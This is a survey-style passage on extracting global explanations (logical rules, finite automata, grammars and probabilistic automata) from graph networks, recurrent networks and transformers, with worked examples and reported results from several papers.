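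Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, also build global rules from local explanations, but their local explanations are proofs. Their network, a simple graph convolution, classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It averages the words over each paper and its neighbours, then applies a linear formula. Each word in each nearby paper therefore adds a fixed amount to one topic's lead over another, so the proof needs only arithmetic.

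Suppose four words add 4, 3, 2 and −1 to the lead of "databases" over the only other class. The program checks whether removing words outside the explanation could make the lead negative. In the worst case, all of those words that raise the lead are removed and the one that lowers it stays.

- Drop the 4: the worst case is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so it can go.
- Drop the 3 as well: 2 − 1 = 1, so it can go too.
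- Drop the 2 as well: the lead is −1, so this word has to stay.
- Drop the −1: the lead is still 2 − 1 = 1, so it can go.

The explanation is the word worth 2, the least helpful of the three, because the program tried removing the others first. The guarantee covers only the removal of words that are present, so adding a new word could still change the topic.

To generalise, Cavalcante and Rocha keep each word and its distance in links, but not which neighbour it came from. A condition might be "the explanation contains 'query' in a paper one link away". They then train a single decision tree to predict the network's answers from these conditions and turn each path into a rule. Like TREPAN's tree, it learns from the network's outputs, but it receives explanations instead of raw inputs. The table compares the method, AXSGC, with LogicXGNN, an earlier rule extractor.

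| Dataset | AXSGC: fidelity | AXSGC: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100.0% | 6 | 100.0% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the proofs do not carry over to the global rules. The fidelity figures also mean something different from those for the promoter rules, because checking a condition requires running the network on the paper and computing its explanation. That explanation keeps only words that favour the predicted topic over some rival, so the tree's inputs already contain strong hints about the answer it has to predict. High fidelity therefore shows that the rules summarise the explanations well, but it is weaker evidence that a person could predict the network's answer from the paper alone.

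### Conflicts, gaps and names

Two local rules can apply to the same input and give different outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely for anchors, because each one is precise, and recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. Such conflicts are more serious for the judges, because GloVE collects reasons on both sides. One text can support the rule "harmful IF violence DESPITE culinary context" and another "harmless IF culinary context DESPITE violence". A new question about butchering an animal satisfies both rules, and they don't determine which label it should get.

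Other inputs satisfy no rule. For a neural network that predicted re-arrest, the average anchor applied to only 1.1% of test cases. Choosing anchors that overlap as little as possible helps. On the same data, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the cases for boosted trees. Coverage is especially low near the boundary between two answers. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a man a 0.57 probability of a high income, and his anchor needed nine of his twelve features. GloVE's format also leaves some inputs uncovered. In the invented example, a violent request with no redeeming context fails the rule because the rule needs at least one of the DESPITE concepts, so another rule has to cover it. AXSGC's tree assigns exactly one rule to every node, so it has neither problem.

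Anchors for text use words that are present or absent, which puts them among the least abstract explanations in the survey by Madsen and colleagues. A concept such as "distressing imagery" is easier to understand, but one language model proposed it, another accepted it, and a person or a program still has to decide whether a new text contains it. A wrong prediction may therefore come from the rule or from the way it was applied.

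Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as causally sufficient to flip the judge's decision, but their verifier only compares each concept with the words LIME selected. "Cut off" fits "distressing imagery" whether or not the judge responds to imagery, and it would fit "violent language" equally well. A direct test would change the concept in the text and run the judge again, for example by asking about the fish without mentioning cooking.

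## An automaton from a recurrent network that checks brackets

The promoter network always received 57 letters, but a recurrent network can read a string of any length, so a global explanation of it must also cover strings longer than any in its training data. A finite automaton can do this because it too reads one symbol at a time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata from networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets, e-mail addresses and other kinds of strings. Several of these networks classified all their training data correctly, but the extraction revealed simple strings that they misclassified.

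### Two machines that read one symbol at a time

For each symbol x, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state h, also called its state vector,

h_t = g(h_t−1, x_t)

and after the last symbol a classifier f(h) outputs accept or reject. In the simplest design, g multiplies the old state and the new symbol by weights, adds the results and squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Two widely used designs, the GRU and the LSTM, add gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps.

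In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. The automaton begins in its start state and accepts a string if it ends in one of its accepting states. This one accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
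| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

On the string 1011, it moves to odd, odd, even and then odd, so it accepts the string. The set of strings that an automaton accepts is its language, and the languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. Recognising a regular language takes a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is.

A network's state vector can take an enormous number of values, so extracting an automaton requires deciding which vectors count as the same state. Two strings can share a state if every continuation gets the same answer after both. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the language's automaton, so its vectors can be expected to form such groups.

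### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used networks in which each state neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1. They cut this range into q equal intervals. With N state neurons, this divides the state space into q^N cells, each a possible state of the automaton.

The program starts in the cell that contains the network's initial state vector. It feeds the network each symbol in turn and records which cell the new vector lands in. If the cell is new, it becomes a state, and the program explores it in the same way, using the first vector that reached it. If the cell is already known, the program only records the transition. When no cells are left to explore, a standard algorithm merges all states that give the same result for every continuation.

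In the worked example, the network has two neurons and q is 3, which gives nine cells. The exploration reaches six of them. After merging, the automaton accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

Different values of q can produce different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest q whose automaton classifies every training string correctly. They tested this on networks with eight state neurons that had learned the language of a random ten-state automaton from 1,000 examples. On strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, and the chosen automata 0.02%.

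That is an excellent result for recovering the language, which was Omlin and Giles's aim. As with the promoter rules, it is less good as an explanation, since the automata and the networks must have disagreed on about 4.5% of these strings. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to state vectors that become less stable as strings get longer, a weakness the automata cannot show because their states do not drift.

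The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 256 cells and fifty give 2^50, or about 10^15. The exploration visits only reachable cells, but there can still be too many of them. When Weiss and colleagues ran this method with q = 2 on their own networks, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They usually classified the strings they did cover correctly, but perhaps only because nearly every vector had its own cell.

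Other researchers group the state vectors with a clustering algorithm, such as k-means, instead of cutting the space into equal cells. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* explains that this relies on the hypothesis that clusters of vectors correspond to states of the automaton. With k-means, the user must choose the number of clusters in advance. Both approaches fix the partition before extraction starts, and neither detects when it is too coarse.

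### Learning an automaton from two kinds of query

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a program can learn any regular language exactly if it can make two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string the automaton gets wrong. TREPAN, the program that grew a decision tree from a network's answers, used only membership queries.

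Angluin's algorithm, L*, fills in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, and each column for a possible ending. The entry is 1 if the beginning and the ending together form a string in the language, and 0 otherwise. If the rows for two beginnings have different entries, the automaton needs a different state for each.

For "odd number of 1s", the table starts with the empty string as its only beginning and its only ending. The empty string has no 1s, so its entry is 0. L* then checks where each symbol leads. The string 0 also gets 0, so it can share a state with the empty string. The string 1 gets 1, which matches no existing state, so it becomes a second state. To check where each symbol leads from the second state, L* adds 10 and 11.

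| Beginning | Entry for the empty ending | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | Even |
| 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 0 | 0 | Even |
| 10 | 1 | Odd |
| 11 | 0 | Even |

Every symbol now leads to a known state, and the table contains the two-state automaton above. Filling the table took five membership queries. An equivalence query would confirm that the automaton is correct.

L* needs a counterexample for some languages, such as the strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. The same steps produce two states, because 1 and 11 both get 0 and are treated as the same state. The proposed automaton accepts only strings without any 1s, so 111 is a counterexample. L* uses it to add a column for the ending 1. In this column the beginning 1 gets 0, because 11 is not in the language, and the beginning 11 gets 1, because 111 is. The two beginnings become separate states, which gives the automaton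 the three states it needs.

L* creates a new state only when it has found that two beginnings behave differently, so it never proposes an automaton with more states than the smallest correct one.

### How a network can answer an equivalence query

Weiss and colleagues used a trained network in place of the language. A membership query only requires running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Testing random strings works badly when the proposed automaton is nearly right, because it and the network will agree on most of them.

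Their program instead builds a second, rough automaton from the network's state vectors, in the manner of Omlin and Giles. The partition starts as a single cell, and the program makes it finer only when it has to. The program explores the network and the proposed automaton in parallel, symbol by symbol, and records which of the automaton's states goes with each cell. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

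1. The network and the automaton classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the automaton.
2. Two strings land in the same cell but lead to different states of the automaton. Some ending must then make the automaton accept one string and reject the other. The program adds this ending to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton about either, the program has found a counterexample. If it agrees about both, the network itself distinguishes the two strings, so the cell was too coarse. The program splits the cell and starts the exploration again.

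Suppose a network has learned to accept strings with an odd number of 1s, and the proposed automaton rejects everything. The program soon tries the string 1, which the network accepts, so 1 is a counterexample. Now suppose the proposed automaton is the correct one, with two states. While there is only one cell, it contains both the empty string and 1, which reach different states of the automaton, even and odd. The network agrees with the automaton on both strings, rejecting the first and accepting the second, so the program splits the cell. After the split, 0, 10 and 11 land in the expected cells, and the program accepts the automaton.

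To split a cell, the program fits a classifier that draws a curved boundary around one state vector to separate it from the others. This adds one cell. The first split is much finer, because the program might otherwise accept a tiny, wrong automaton. It cuts along the ten dimensions in which the vectors differ most, producing up to 1,024 cells. The user must also supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

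### What is guaranteed

Every counterexample is genuine because the program has run the string through the network. Each state of the extracted automaton therefore reflects a difference the network makes between particular strings, and the automaton never has more states than the network's language requires. Methods with a fixed partition lack this property, since a badly placed cut can create unnecessary states.

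But the program can accept an automaton that does not match the network, because the exploration follows only one vector from each cell. Suppose the network above starts making mistakes after forty 1s. The exploration stopped at strings of two symbols, so the program would still accept the two-state automaton. Finer cells make such a mismatch less likely but do not rule it out.

Weiss and colleagues report one such failure, in which the program accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. The LSTM was one of 54 networks that had learned random regular languages. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the program accepted an automaton for exactly the intended language in 36 cases. It also recovered all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. Random sampling can add a statistical guarantee, an idea that goes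 back to Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988).

The method never inspects the weights, but it needs the state vectors as well as the answers, so black-box access is not enough.

### Brackets, one level at a time

The bracket experiment used an alphabet of the 26 letters and the two round brackets. A string was valid if every opening bracket had a matching closing one, whatever letters stood between them. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each, with brackets nested up to 11 levels deep. They made the invalid strings by slightly altering valid ones. Both networks classified all their training strings correctly.

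The extraction ran for up to 400 seconds on each network. The first automata from L* handled only shallow nesting, and each counterexample added one more level. For comparison, the researchers also ran L* with random strings instead of the parallel exploration.

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Deepest nesting learned | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
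| GRU | Parallel exploration | 8 levels | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 levels | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Parallel exploration | 8 levels | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 levels | 94.19% |

For the GRU, parallel exploration found each counterexample in less than 11 seconds. Random search found its second after 33 seconds and then found no more. An automaton that handles eight levels of nesting is wrong about every valid string with nine, but it could still score 99.98% because few of the training strings can have been that deep.

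The second-to-last counterexample for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The random search found no such string. The next automaton had to reproduce the network's mistake, so it resembled the one for balanced brackets but was no longer quite right. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had learned accidental features of its training data instead of the intended rule. A simple k-means extraction with up to 100 clusters produced, at best, an approximation of three levels of nesting, which also accepted some unbalanced strings.

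### An e-mail address without an @

Another LSTM was trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, such as those ending in .com or .net. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction showed that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so they were unlikely to reveal mistakes on kinds of string the generator rarely produced.

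In this case the extraction did not produce a usable automaton. After 178 seconds L* proposed one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. Each counterexample still shows how the network classifies a particular string, which anyone can check by running the network. K-means produced an automaton that rejected every string, and 400 seconds of random search found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

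A third network, an LSTM, shows the difference between expected and actual behaviour most clearly. It was trained to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them, and it made no mistakes on 20,000 training and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds L* proposed exactly the automaton for this language, and a person who knew the task would have approved it. The program kept searching and, 85 seconds later, found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training strings and on at least 99.9% of random ones. This larger automaton described the network far better than the first one did, but few people could follow it.

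Weiss and colleagues found such cases "annoyingly frequent". L* does not tolerate noise, so when a network behaves irregularly, the automaton keeps growing and extraction becomes extremely slow. Some automata would have exceeded 30,000 states, so the researchers set time limits and used the last automaton proposed.

### Unlimited nesting needs more than a finite automaton

No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets of every depth. Suppose an automaton has ten states and reads each of the eleven strings made of 0 to 10 opening brackets. At least two of these strings must lead to the same state, for example those with four and seven brackets. If four closing brackets are added to each, the automaton again ends in the same state for both, so it gives both the same answer. But the first string is now balanced and the second is not. The same argument works for any number of states.

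An automaton that handles eight levels needs ten states, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for strings that are already invalid. Each further level adds a state. None of the extracted automata expresses the rule that brackets must match, so a reader has to infer it from how the series grows. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss) turns such a series into a grammar. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses automata that read trees instead of strings.

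The network may have the same depth limit as the automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, summarise research suggesting that simple recurrent networks and GRUs, as trained in practice, have a finite memory, while LSTMs can keep a count that grows with the string. A depth-limited automaton may therefore be the right kind of description for the GRU but only an approximation for the LSTM. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting an automaton with a counter for LSTMs. The bracket experiment cannot show whether the network has a depth limit, because the automaton may lack a level either because the network cannot handle it or because the extraction had no time to reach it.

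### Merging states instead of splitting them

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid equivalence queries altogether. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each beginning of these strings. The tree only memorises the sample. The program then merges two states if the network gives both the same answer and their state vectors point in nearly the same direction:

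cos(h_i, h_j) > 1 − κ

where κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01.

For the rule "odd number of 1s", the string 11 produces the states (empty), 1 and 11. The network rejects both the empty string and 11. If the vectors for these two strings are also similar, the program merges their states, so reading a 1 in state 1 leads back to the start. This loop lets the automaton classify strings of any length, although the sample contained only short ones.

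With 300 sample strings, the method always recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, whereas k-means reached only 57%. The result depends heavily on the tolerance κ. With κ = 0.5, the program merged too many states for the language of strings that repeat "ab" any number of times, and the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string.

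All the networks in these tests reached 100% accuracy on new, longer strings. An automaton that matched the language would therefore also match the network, so the tests don't measure how well the method describes a network that makes mistakes. The method might miss a mistake, because it can detect one only if the sample contains it.

Merrill and Tsilivis also extracted automata from the same network at different points in its training. A network for the sixth Tomita language had 100% accuracy after both 2 and 20 passes through the training data, but the extraction needed far fewer strings to find the correct automaton after 20 passes. For most of the languages, the merged automata tended to have fewer states as training went on. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push the numbers in the state vector towards −1 and 1, so that strings with the same meaning end up with nearly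 the same vector.

### An automaton that forms during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed this process from the beginning. Their recurrent network had 100 units and learned to output 1 if a string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. It trained on all strings of up to 10 symbols, yet with enough training data such a network could classify strings of 10,000 symbols correctly.

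After each pass through the training data, they extracted an automaton by treating almost identical state vectors as one state. At first it had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, so the network was memorising. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network then started to classify strings of every length correctly.

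The researchers explain the merging by the fact that the network's output changes smoothly with its state. If two strings need the same output and have similar states, moving the states closer together is sometimes the fastest way to reduce the error. Their simplified model predicts that two states merge if they need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data and

C < N × G^(n − m)

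where C is a constant that depends on the network, N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G, which is less than 1, measures how much the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states at each step. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and sufficiently long strings. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged did need the same outputs after every continuation.

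Many pairs of states that could have merged did not, so the final automaton had far more than two states. The standard merging algorithm reduced it to the same two-state automaton that L* found above. The two-state version gives the same answers as the larger one, so it predicts the network's answers equally well. However, it oversimplifies how the network stores a string, because it leaves out distinctions that the network still makes internally.

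The model considers only two states at a time and leaves out noise and other influences on training. Van Rossem and Saxe also warn that an automaton may not fully describe networks that handle more complex or continuous data. The merging was less clear in a transformer.

### Probabilities and larger alphabets

The networks described so far only accept or reject strings. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to language models, which output a probability for each possible next symbol. Two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so their algorithm treats them as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* also extracts automata with numerical outputs and uses the network's state vectors to decide which possible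 counterexamples to try first.

A DFA needs a table entry for every symbol, which is impossible if the inputs are measurements instead of letters. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses a type of automaton that can handle very large or infinite alphabets. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's design and training to make extraction easier. Its goal is an accurate automaton that turns one string into another, and the network is only a means of finding it. This suits someone who plans to replace the network with the automaton, but it does not help explain a network already in use.

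## Automata and grammars from transformers

The extraction methods for recurrent networks rely on the vector the network carries from one symbol to the next, which a transformer does not have. A transformer processes all the symbols of a string at once, and to classify a string with one more symbol, it starts again with the longer string. The input vector for each symbol also depends on its position, so a 1 in third place has a different vector from a 1 in fourth place. Weiss and colleagues noted in 2019 that their algorithm for language models would run on a transformer, since it needs only the outputs, but that the analogy between the network and an automaton would no longer hold. Two groups proposed ways to handle this in 2024.

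### Copying the transformer into a recurrent network

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Their BERT transformers learned to accept or reject strings from 16 regular languages. BERT puts a special marker in front of each string, and the last layer's vector for that marker, which has 32 numbers in this study, determines the answer.

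The recurrent network had to match both the transformer's answers and this vector. Its training minimised

loss = penalty for different answers + α Σ_x |Rep(x) − State(x)|

where Rep(x) is the transformer's vector for the string x, State(x) is the recurrent network's state after the last symbol, and α balances the two parts. Weiss and colleagues' method for recurrent networks, which combines L* with a partition of the state space, then produced the automaton.

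For eight of the 16 languages, the transformer, the recurrent network and the automaton agreed on every test string. The table shows five of the other eight.

| Language | Transformer correct | Recurrent network agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets nested up to 4 levels | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
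| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The parity row is odd. The automaton came from the recurrent network, but it matched the transformer almost perfectly while the recurrent network matched the transformer only half the time, so the two must have disagreed on about half the strings. Perhaps the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer and the extraction stopped at a tiny automaton that did the same, but then the recurrent network should have been able to copy such simple behaviour.

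Where the transformer had not fully learned the language, the automata had around 30 states, although fewer than ten are typically enough for these languages. Zhang and colleagues see the extra states as evidence that transformers memorise common patterns instead of learning the rule. The extra states could also come from the recurrent network, because L* adds states for any irregularity in the network it queries, and the recurrent network matched the transformer on only 65% of the strings for divisibility by 3.

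### Using the last activations as the state

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the recurrent network unnecessary and use the transformer's activations just before the output layer as its state. To find the state after another symbol, they add the symbol and run the transformer on the whole longer string. They leave the rest of Weiss and colleagues' method unchanged.

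In a recurrent network, two strings with the same state vector get the same answer after every continuation, because the network computes its next state from that vector. This may not be true of a transformer, which does not compute its next activations from its final activations alone. Suppose a transformer has learned to accept strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. It rejects both 1 and 11, so it could give them the same final activations, although only 11 becomes valid after another 1. No partition of the activations could then separate the two strings, but L* would still tell them apart by querying longer ones.

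Adriaensen and Maene's main experiment avoids this problem by training the transformer to output the automaton's state at every position. They therefore extract a Moore machine, an automaton that has an output for each state instead of only accepting or rejecting. Moore machines also suit other common training tasks. For the language that repeats "01" any number of times, the correct automaton has three states, and each task gives them different outputs:

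| State | Predict the state | Accept or reject | Predict what may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (start) | 1 | Accept | 0 or the end |
| Waiting for a 1 | 2 | Reject | 1 |
| Beyond repair | 3 | Reject | Nothing |

The third state is a rejecting state that a string enters after 00, for example, and can never leave. In this version of L*, the table holds these outputs instead of 1s and 0s.

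The transformers had one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers. The researchers trained three for each of the seven languages on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols and tested them on 1,000 strings of 100 symbols. The languages Grid 2 and Grid 3 describe a walk along a row of two or three squares, where 0 and 1 are steps in opposite directions and a step past the end has no effect. The percentages are for the last ten positions of the test strings.

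| Language | Correct machine recovered | Transformer correct | Machine agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Starts with 1 | 2 of 3 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Grid 2 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Grid 3 | 3 of 3 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Brackets, 1 level | 3 of 3 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Brackets, 2 levels | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 2 of 3 | 45.8% | 49.6% |

Parity shows that extraction can recover the correct machine without explaining the network. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than guessing near the end of the long strings. The extraction still produced the correct parity machine for two of the three networks. As with recurrent networks, its search covered only short strings, so it missed the transformers' later mistakes. Adriaensen and Maene cite a proof that transformers can in principle compute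 parity, but in experiments, including that of Zhang and colleagues, transformers fail to learn it from examples.

When the extracted machine is correct, every mistake by the transformer counts as a disagreement, so the last two columns are identical for the other languages.

### Training only on valid strings

Some studies train a transformer only on valid strings, much as language models learn from text people have written. Adriaensen and Maene found that transformers trained this way do not learn the rejecting state that a string can never leave.

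The network predicts after every symbol, so it also learns from every beginning of a training string. If a language has no permanent rejecting state, as with parity and the two grids, these beginnings can include strings that the language rejects. But once a string enters a permanent rejecting state, no continuation can make it valid, so it never appears as the beginning of a valid string.

The extraction recovered both grid machines in all three runs. For "only 1s", the transformers were wrong at all of the last ten positions in the test strings, which included invalid strings. The extracted machine agreed completely with the transformers. It was the correct machine without its rejecting state, so its single remaining state accepted everything. The machine therefore shows which language the network learned instead of "only 1s", which the 0% accuracy alone does not.

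The results for brackets were less clear. With two levels, all three extractions ran out of time, and the last machines they produced agreed with the transformers on 62.1% of predictions. With one level, the paper's table lists two of the three machines as correct. This count can't be right if the rejecting state was included, because the machines agreed fully with transformers that were always wrong at these positions.

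### A perfect score for the wrong language

Adriaensen and Maene's other finding concerns sequence accuracy, a score researchers often use for networks that predict which symbols may come next. The network counts as accepting a string if it predicts that every symbol is allowed and that the string may end where it does. If it predicts that any symbol is not allowed, the string counts as rejected, whatever it predicts for the rest.

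Suppose a network has learned the two-state Grid 2 machine, with the outputs "0 or the end" and "1", instead of the three-state machine for "01" repeated. On the string 001, it correctly predicts that the second 0 is not allowed, so the string counts as rejected. It then stays in the same state after the second 0, returns to the start after the 1 and predicts that the string may end, whereas the correct machine would be in its rejecting state. This mistake doesn't affect sequence accuracy, so the network could score 100% without having learned that, after some errors, no continuation can make a string valid.

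This argument follows from the definition of the score. The network and the scoring rule together recognise the right strings, so a developer who always applies that rule will get correct results. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network itself represents the language correctly.

### Grammars from yes-or-no answers

For nested languages, even a faithful automaton quickly becomes too large to read as the nesting gets deeper. With one kind of bracket, each level of nesting adds only one state, but with round and square brackets the automaton also has to remember which kind is open at every level. For eight levels that takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 states plus one rejecting state, compared with ten states for round brackets alone. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) finds the same exponential growth for a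 wider class of nested languages, and shows that a deep transformer can avoid it by processing one level of nesting after another in successive layers. An automaton that reads from left to right could therefore match such a network's answers but misrepresent how it computes them.

A grammar can describe all depths with three rules, in which S stands for any balanced string:

```
S → (nothing)
S → ( S ) S
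S → [ S ] S
```

In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, a work in progress dated November 2026, da Silva and Yovine extract visibly pushdown grammars from transformers. In these grammars, each symbol always opens a level of nesting, closes one or does neither. An earlier method for recurrent networks looked for counterexamples in the network's internal state. Da Silva and Yovine's version is black-box and uses only the network's decisions to accept or reject.

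The method represents a balanced string as a tree. Each opening bracket has two branches, one for what is inside the brackets and one for the closing bracket and whatever follows it. The string (()) becomes

```
(
├── (
│   ├── nothing
│   └── ) ── nothing
└── ) ── nothing
```

A version of L* for trees learns an automaton that reads each tree from its leaves to its root, and the program then converts the automaton into a grammar.

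To answer an equivalence query, the program draws random trees and compares the automaton's answers with the network's. If it finds no disagreement, it accepts the automaton. In the i-th test, the number of trees is

n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

where ε is the share of disagreements the user will tolerate and δ is the permitted probability of accepting an automaton that exceeds it. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs

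100 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 368.9

so the program draws 369 trees. If the automaton were wrong on more than 1% of trees, the chance that all 369 would agree is less than 0.99^369, or about 0.0245, which is below δ/2. Each later test adds about 69 trees, which halves the permitted chance again. Over any number of tests, the chances add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

The guarantee covers only trees drawn in the same way as the sample. Da Silva and Yovine's transformer run also used looser settings, with ε and δ both 0.05 and a maximum depth of 5, because each query takes time. With these settings, the first test needs only 74 trees, and passing it reveals little about deeper nesting.

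### Accepted strings that no such grammar allows

Many random trees represent unbalanced strings, such as ")(". The earlier method marks these as rejected without querying the network, because a visibly pushdown grammar can't produce them. Da Silva and Yovine query the network anyway. If it accepts one, they call that string a witness, and it proves that no such grammar describes the network completely.

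As a control, they ran the method on 15 artificial languages that do have such grammars, and none of the 24,228 queries about unbalanced strings produced a witness. They then tested a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced round brackets. They made 78 queries about unbalanced strings while the earlier procedure ran, and the transformer accepted 33. When the learner also used these answers to build its automaton, it made 12,001 such queries and the transformer accepted 9,535. Of these, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

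Both procedures produced a grammar for balanced brackets, and the two grammars agreed on every balanced string in the comparison sample. Each grammar describes the transformer's answers on balanced strings but leaves out the unbalanced strings that the transformer wrongly accepted, so anyone who read only the grammar would think that the transformer had learned the task.

The learner chose which strings to query, so the 79% acceptance rate does not estimate how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general. A second transformer by the same researcher made the opposite error, rejecting every non-empty string in the sample.

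The automaton that included the witnesses had 53 states, while the earlier procedure's had 2. The method itself can add states, so the larger number doesn't mean that the transformer's behaviour is very complicated. When da Silva and Yovine ran the method on an artificial target that accepts every string, which one state could describe, the automaton had 21 states. Several trees can represent the same balanced string, and the method rejects all but one of them to avoid duplicates, so the automaton also has to distinguish between trees that represent the same string.

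### Automata with probabilities

An automaton that imitates a language model must give a probability for every possible next symbol. Weighted automata attach a number to each transition. In a probabilistic automaton, these numbers are probabilities, and each state also has a probability that the text ends there. For example, if an automaton starts in a state that emits "a" and returns to itself with probability 0.6, and ends the text with probability 0.4, the string "aa" has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144.

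Weiss and colleagues used a tolerance to decide which states to merge, but equality within a tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.38 count as equal, and so do 0.38 and 0.46, but 0.30 and 0.46 do not. Their algorithm therefore splits groups of states until all members of a group are within the tolerance of one another.

It recovered the correct automata, with nine, five and four states, from recurrent networks trained on three small artificial languages. On a harder language with 60 symbols, it stopped at its limit of 5,000 states, and the automaton's most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 59% of cases. A table listing the symbol that most often follows each sequence of four differed from the network in only 28.5% of cases, though it had 127,817 entries.

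Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019. They restricted its output with a guide, an automaton that lists the permitted symbols at each step. In one experiment, the guide allowed only numbers between 0 and 1, written one digit at a time. They extracted an automaton after 30 seconds of learning, then drew 10,000 numbers from it and 10,000 from GPT-2 with the same guide. Three statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samples (p-values of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.86), so the automaton closely matched the guided GPT-2, as far as samples of this size can show.

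They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the pieces of text it writes in one step, each of which can contain several digits. They first compared the numbers by sorting them into ten equal ranges, which amounts to comparing the first digit after the decimal point. After 300 seconds, the automaton did not differ significantly from GPT-2 on this test (p = 0.76). With 20 ranges, the difference was highly significant.

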